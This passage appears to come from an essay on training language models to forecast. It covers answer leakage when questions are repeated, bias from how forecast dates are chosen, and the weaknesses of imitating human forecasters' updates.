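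Repeating a question is risky too. Turtel and colleagues (2025) showed each question only once, because on a second pass the model has memorized the answer and "learns the future". Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, makes two passes over 1,024 questions, but most of the improvement comes in the first. The same problem could arise in a single pass if each question is forecast on several dates. For example, the model may learn the outcome when it trains on a question's January forecast, before it trains on the March one. Putting all the dates for a question into the same training step would avoid this.

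The choice of forecast dates can also teach a model the wrong response to passing time. In *Do Your Own Research*, the forecast dates fall 7 to 90 days before a question resolves, so they depend on the outcome. On deadline questions, a forecast date more than 90 days before the deadline is possible only if the question resolved early, which nearly always means "yes". A model could learn to give high probabilities whenever the deadline is far away. It is safer to choose a random date between a question's opening and its scheduled close, as in the 2025 study.

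A model trained to imitate human forecasters would probably copy their errors, even though their records offer far more updates than outcomes to learn from. Most Good Judgment volunteers' last forecasts were slightly too close to their first ones, and in card experiments people underreact to strong evidence and overreact to weak evidence. In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, people improved from 39% to 47% over five rounds, while the Bayesian program improved from 58% to 81%. Qiu and colleagues deliberately trained their models on the program's behaviour instead of people's.

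Imitating only superforecasters would avoid some of these errors, but a model that copied the size of their updates without matching the accuracy of their first forecasts would correct its own mistakes too slowly. Human records could still help teach a model how to research a question and explain a revision, as long as later training on outcomes determines how much it changes its forecasts.
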